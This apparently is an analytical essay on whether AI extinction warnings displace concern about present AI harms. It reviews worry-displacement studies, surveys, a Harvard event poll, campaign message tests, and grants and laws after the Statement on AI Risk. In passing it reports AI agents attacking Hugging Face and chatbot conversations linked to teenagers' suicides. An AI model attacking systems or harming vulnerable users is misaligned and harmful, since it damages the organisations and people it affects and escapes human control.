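The experiments tested what individual readers think, but much of the original complaint was about institutions and who gets their time and money. Price mentions a *Washington Post* article, published a week after the *Nature* editorial, on how Stanford and other elite universities had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". The critics it quoted complained that one kind of catastrophe was occupying talented people "to the exclusion of many others". Donors and professors could influence students' career choices even if the general public remained as worried about jobs as before.

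Britain's House of Lords also worried about distraction, saying that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not divert policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Its near-term security concerns included cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. The Lords committee considered catastrophe less likely but said it could not be ruled out. The same article adds a complaint from the global South that talk of existential risk among the rich attracts capital into the digital economy while poorer countries bear the costs. The article cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate large language models. An experiment on American and British volunteers can't test whether such talk harms poorer countries.

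*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the institutional argument from two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, including more hype and investment in AI. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion that such talk is a distraction follows if both premises are true, so a critic has to dispute one of them.

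The paper disputes both that talk of extinction brought money into AI and that this money distracts from present harms. It argues that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment. That success drew investors into AI, and the rush of development then alarmed people about existential risk, so the critics have cause and effect the wrong way round. Even if the talk did bring in money, the paper argues, the money need not distract anyone from present harms. Companies have their own reasons to worry about those harms, because a chatbot that insults customers damages the brand. The paper finds it plausible that executives who resist regulation and ask to regulate themselves could well distract from current harms, but it doubts that talk of extinction gave them their influence.

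The argument about ChatGPT is reasonable but limited. Investment can cause alarm and alarm can attract further investment, so showing that one came first doesn't settle whether the other had an effect. Neither premise is about public opinion, and both could be true even if everyone in a country gave the same answers as the Zurich control groups.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* contrasts the experiments with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around documented social, political, economic and environmental harms. The two findings are compatible, because officials could overlook a harm that most voters have noticed. Officials take their agenda more from summits, advisers and lobbyists than from opinion polls.

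When the study came out, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, said he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier for other reasons. In the same comment, which the blog post quotes, he drew this distinction between the effect on individual opinions, which the study tested, and the effect on the coalitions that lobby for policy. He thought the fear about coalitions had not come true either. Since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, he wrote, the people concerned with AI safety and those concerned with AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, despite their general unwillingness to work together.

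The blog post's author thinks the harm runs the other way, and says that the association with AI ethics had made "safety" an unwelcome word to the American administration and many in Congress, including people who would listen to the case about extinction if someone could explain it to them. Both describe Washington from experience, and neither counts bills, grants or hearings.

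## Other evidence on whether one AI worry displaces another

Psychologists were studying whether one fear crowds out another long before Hoes and Gilardi tested the idea with AI headlines. Most of this earlier research concerns farming, terrorism and the COVID-19 pandemic, so it applies to AI only by analogy. But a pandemic is a far stronger test than five headlines, and some of the studies followed the same people for months.

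### The finite pool of worry

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so that one fear displaces another. The Association for Psychological Science credits Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer with coining the term in 1991. Weber (2006), a psychologist, used it to warn climate campaigners that raising concern about global warming with vivid, frightening images might lower concern about other dangers, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". Critics of the extinction warnings similarly fear that those warnings will reduce concern about other AI risks.

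Her main evidence was an experiment with Argentine farmers, part of the project behind *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (2004). The farmers chose crops in two imaginary seasons, the second with a forecast of bad weather, and rated their worries from 0 to 10. In the second season, worry about the climate rose and worry about Argentina's politics fell, although nothing about politics had changed.

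The result fits the hypothesis, but as in the Zurich experiments, the new information may have changed how people used the scale rather than how they felt. The forecast also came in the second round, so some of the fall may come from answering the same question twice. Weber adds that Americans seem to have become less concerned about the environment and civil liberties after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is a plausible example, but many other things changed in those months.

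### Worry and attention during the pandemic

COVID-19 gave researchers a sudden new fear that nearly everybody shared. If worry were finite, worry about climate change should have fallen in 2020.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. They asked four questions about how serious climate change was. Answers to three did not change significantly, and the average answer to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent COVID-19. The two were level as threats to the UK.

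People tweeted about climate change less during the pandemic, although they judged it about as serious as before. Evensen and colleagues also counted some 124 million tweets from the UK, and the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020.

The survey is a limited test of worry because it asked how serious people believed climate change was, which is closer to a judgment of severity than to a feeling. The 14 months between the two rounds also included school strikes and the Australian wildfires, which might have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. The researchers found no link between having heard of such events and a change in judged seriousness.

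*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) compares that hypothesis with an alternative, a finite pool of attention. Under the alternative, people who attend more to one threat attend less to others, whatever happens to their worry. In the United States, Italy and China, the researchers found that as attention to and worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. The study found little evidence for the finite pool of worry, an idea that Weber, one of the researchers, had done much to bring into the climate debate.

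*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, an earlier poster on the project by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), used about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. Psychologists call this spread of a bad feeling from one thing to others affect generalisation. As the pandemic took over Twitter and the news, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but attention to unemployment and the economy rose.

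That last finding matters for AI. The pandemic was destroying jobs, so news about the virus was often also about unemployment. Extinction from AI does not cause job loss, but both worries are about the same technology and the same few companies. News of one may therefore remind people of the other, whereas news of a virus does not remind them of melting glaciers. If so, the pandemic studies probably overstate how much attention extinction warnings would take from job loss.

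On the other hand, worry about dependence on chatbots may be easier to dislodge than worry about climate change, because it is only a few years old. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry by 2020, since beliefs grow more stable as people become familiar with a subject.

Some researchers read the pandemic evidence differently. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, a study of Twitter from 2019 to 2021, supports the original hypothesis. As COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, tweets about climate change became less negative and expressed less fear and anger. But tweets come only from people who choose to post that day. If anxious people switched from tweeting about the climate to tweeting about the virus, the same pattern would appear even if they were still as worried about the climate. *Finite pool of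 worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* describes scholars as divided, with survey research appearing to favour finite attention.

*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review, also calls the evidence mixed, and cites work showing that worry about climate change falls during armed conflicts. People may be revising their priorities in such cases. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* points out that someone facing an immediate threat to life may deliberately decide that a chronic hazard can wait. A survey would not distinguish that person from someone who had no capacity left for more worry.

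### Why a correlation cannot settle the matter

People who worry about one harm from AI tend to worry about the others, and in the Clearer Thinking study the average correlation was 0.48. That correlation doesn't rule out that fear of extinction displaces fear of job loss, because some people worry more than others about everything.

A small model shows how a general tendency to worry can hide displacement. Let *E* be a person's worry about extinction and *J* their worry about job loss:

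E = g + u

J = g + v − 0.2E

Here *g* is the person's general tendency to worry about AI, and *u* and *v* are whatever makes them worry about extinction or jobs in particular. The last term is displacement, in which each extra point of worry about extinction removes a fifth of a point of worry about jobs. Suppose *g* has a variance of 1.5, *u* and *v* each have a variance of 1, and the three are independent. Substituting the first line into the second gives J = 0.8g − 0.2u + v, and then:

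covariance of E and J = 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0

variance of E = 1.5 + 1 = 2.5

variance of J = 0.64 × 1.5 + 0.04 × 1 + 1 = 2.0

correlation = 1.0 / √(2.5 × 2.0) ≈ 0.45

So a survey of these imaginary people would find a correlation of 0.45, close to the real 0.48, even though worry about extinction displaces worry about job loss in every one of them. If there were no displacement and *g* had a variance of 0.8 instead of 1.5, the correlation would be about the same (0.8 / 1.8 ≈ 0.44), so the real figure is compatible with displacement or with none.

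A negative correlation would not prove that one worry displaces another either. In the Argentine study, farmers who worried more about politics worried less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47 in the two seasons. A limited capacity for worry would produce that pattern, but so would a difference in circumstances, if some farms were more exposed to drought and others to taxes.

Following the same people over time is better than comparing different people, because a person's general tendency to worry stays roughly constant and so can't explain much of the change in their worries. The rise in climate worry among people whose worry about COVID-19 had risen is therefore stronger evidence against displacement than any correlation across people. It still isn't proof, since losing a job or a parent could raise all of someone's worries at once.

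### Why some people rejected the Statement on AI Risk

The reasons people give for not making extinction a priority are a rough guide to whether they see these worries as competing. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, which runs the Pulse survey, asked 1,101 Americans on Prolific whether they agreed with the Statement on AI Risk, and why. Its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed into categories, and one answer could fall into several.

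| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection is that problems other than AI should come first. Respondents mentioned nuclear war, pandemics and, very often, climate change. Younger people were much more likely than older ones to raise this objection (43 per cent against 28). No heading covers the critics' complaint that the Statement neglects the harm AI does now, though a few answers came close to it. One respondent called AI ethics undervalued, and another was more afraid of governments using AI on their own people than of a rogue system.

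The wording of the Statement encouraged this reaction, because it puts AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. A respondent who thinks nuclear war is worse may reject the comparison and still want action on AI. Rethink Priorities notes this, and warns that the reasons people give may be rationalisations. The sample was also unweighted, so the percentages are a poor guide to national opinion. The answers do show that many people treat priority as limited, though a person need not treat worry that way.

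Several respondents who thought extinction from AI was far-fetched still wanted AI monitored or regulated to prevent lesser harms. This is weak evidence against the fear that an implausible warning discredits the plausible ones made alongside it.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

The Zurich participants spent about a minute on their headlines. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured the effect of an event lasting about an hour. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, of the university's physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

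The audience answered anonymous questions on their phones beforehand and afterward. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, assuming that nobody outside the companies did much to stop them. They also said whether they agreed with the Statement on AI Risk. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

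The median answer rose from the 40 to 60 per cent range to the 60 to 80 per cent range. Using the middle of each range, the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people (54) kept their estimate, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. Agreement with the Statement rose from 93 to 96 per cent, a difference of about two people, but the share agreeing *strongly* rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
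|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers' views changed most, which makes sense because more of the talk was new to them. But the organisers asked about familiarity only after the event. People shaken by the talk might well have decided that they had known little beforehand, which would produce part of the pattern in the table. The fall among experts comes from two people.

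This audience was very different from the public. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and they already put the risk at about one in two. In 2023, pollsters asked AI researchers a similar question, without the assumption about outside interference, and the median answer was 5 per cent. In a national poll that July, 70 per cent of voters agreed with the Statement, compared with 93 per cent of this audience before the talk.

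The lack of a control group matters less than usual for ruling out outside influences, because little else can have changed people's minds during a single hour in one room. It is still a serious problem, because people who have just listened to a speaker may feel they ought to agree with him or, when asked the same question again, to show that they have learned something. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the pressure to agree. They were also the moderator and the speaker, so they were evaluating their own event.

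The survey has a simpler defect as a test of the distraction hypothesis, because it included no questions about jobs, bias or misinformation. It shows that an hour of argument can raise perceived risk among interested people. Two more questions, asked before and after, would have shown whether their other worries about AI also changed.

### Whether concrete harms move people more

Campaigners also have to choose which AI worries to emphasize, since a leaflet or a film has room for only so many messages. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues argued that people who want governments to reduce extinction risk should mostly talk about concrete harms, such as job loss or danger to children. They said these harms get people to act, and that the resulting pressure produces rules that also help against catastrophe. Their example is the outcry over teenagers who killed themselves after long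 conversations with chatbots. Laws prompted by such cases could require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also be useful if a future system were dangerous in other ways.

They tested campaign messages on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes and asked people which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Inequality, mental health and extinction were more often among the least persuasive, and extinction was the weakest theme.

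The forced choice has an advantage over ordinary ratings because people can't call everything very important. But a theme can come last and still move people, just as extinction can come last on a list of worries and still worry a majority. The design also makes themes compete, so it can't show whether hearing about one weakens the effect of another. To find that out, researchers would have to show some people a message about jobs, some a message about extinction, some both and some neither, and then ask everyone about regulation.

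The researchers also tested only three messages per theme. One message about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for mental health, which was otherwise about zero, neither liked nor disliked on balance. Three differently written messages on extinction might have done better, although the researchers found that theme mattered more than style. They write in their abstract that existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in their results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

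An obvious counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which threatens everyone. The film is often credited with changing opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the threat was not abstract to viewers, who had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions of whom remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This is a good reply, but it means their conclusion depends on when they ran the test. They ran it nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and if people respond to dangers that have some precedent, warnings about AI escaping control may have become more persuasive since.

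Their data on Google searches fit the idea that different worries about AI rise together. Searches for "AI extinction" were rare and peaked when the Statement on AI Risk came out in May 2023. They rose again a little in August 2025, when searches for "AI suicide" surged after news of a 16-year-old's death. Searches for "AI regulation", previously close to zero, also rose then. But searches are a crude measure of worry, and the researchers call them volatile.

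Jobs may be less useful to campaigners than the ranking suggests. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but seldom connected it with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues also acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for the psychology behind their advice. They add that a campaign on present harms could end in shallow measures, such as parental controls, that calm the public.

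Weber describes a habit, the single-action bias, that would lead one AI worry to displace another. People who worry about a risk tend to take one step against it and then stop, because the step relieves the worry. Farmers anxious about the climate changed their irrigation, insured their prices, or lobbied the government, but rarely did more than one of these. Legislators who have passed a law on chatbots for children may likewise feel that they have dealt with AI. A law on extinction risk could equally leave them feeling that discrimination by hiring software is someone else's responsibility.

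### Laws, grants and incompatible remedies

In the months after the Statement, governments and foundations kept addressing AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as the dangers of advanced AI. Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. In 2021 it had given the group $0.57 million over five years. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current effects on people.

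The AI Safety Summit in Britain that same week looks more like displacement. Three of its four discussions of risk were about subjects close to extinction, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The British government said that other international bodies and national governments were already handling the other risks. It is reasonable for a summit to concentrate on dangers that no country can handle alone.

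These facts make the gloomiest predictions of 2023 look wrong, at least for that year, but they can't show that the warnings took nothing away from work on present harms. ChatGPT had drawn enormous interest to AI, so money and bills for every AI problem would probably have increased anyway, and nobody knows whether they would have increased more without the talk of extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so they may have decided on some of these grants before the Statement.

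People who think that worries about AI reinforce each other can accept that budgets are limited and still argue that most remedies don't conflict. An independent audit, for example, can check a model both for racial bias and for whether it helps people make weapons. The strongest objection is that some remedies do conflict. Someone who fears extinction may want a few closely watched companies to control the most powerful systems, but someone who fears the concentration of power would see that control as the harm itself. A researcher who thinks biased output is the main problem may consider a model fixed once the bias is gone and welcome a more capable one, which the person who fears extinction wants to prevent.

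Two people who focus on different AI problems could give identical answers on every rating scale in the Zurich experiments and still want opposite laws, even if neither had become less worried about the other's problem. A legislator with time for one bill would have to disappoint one of them.
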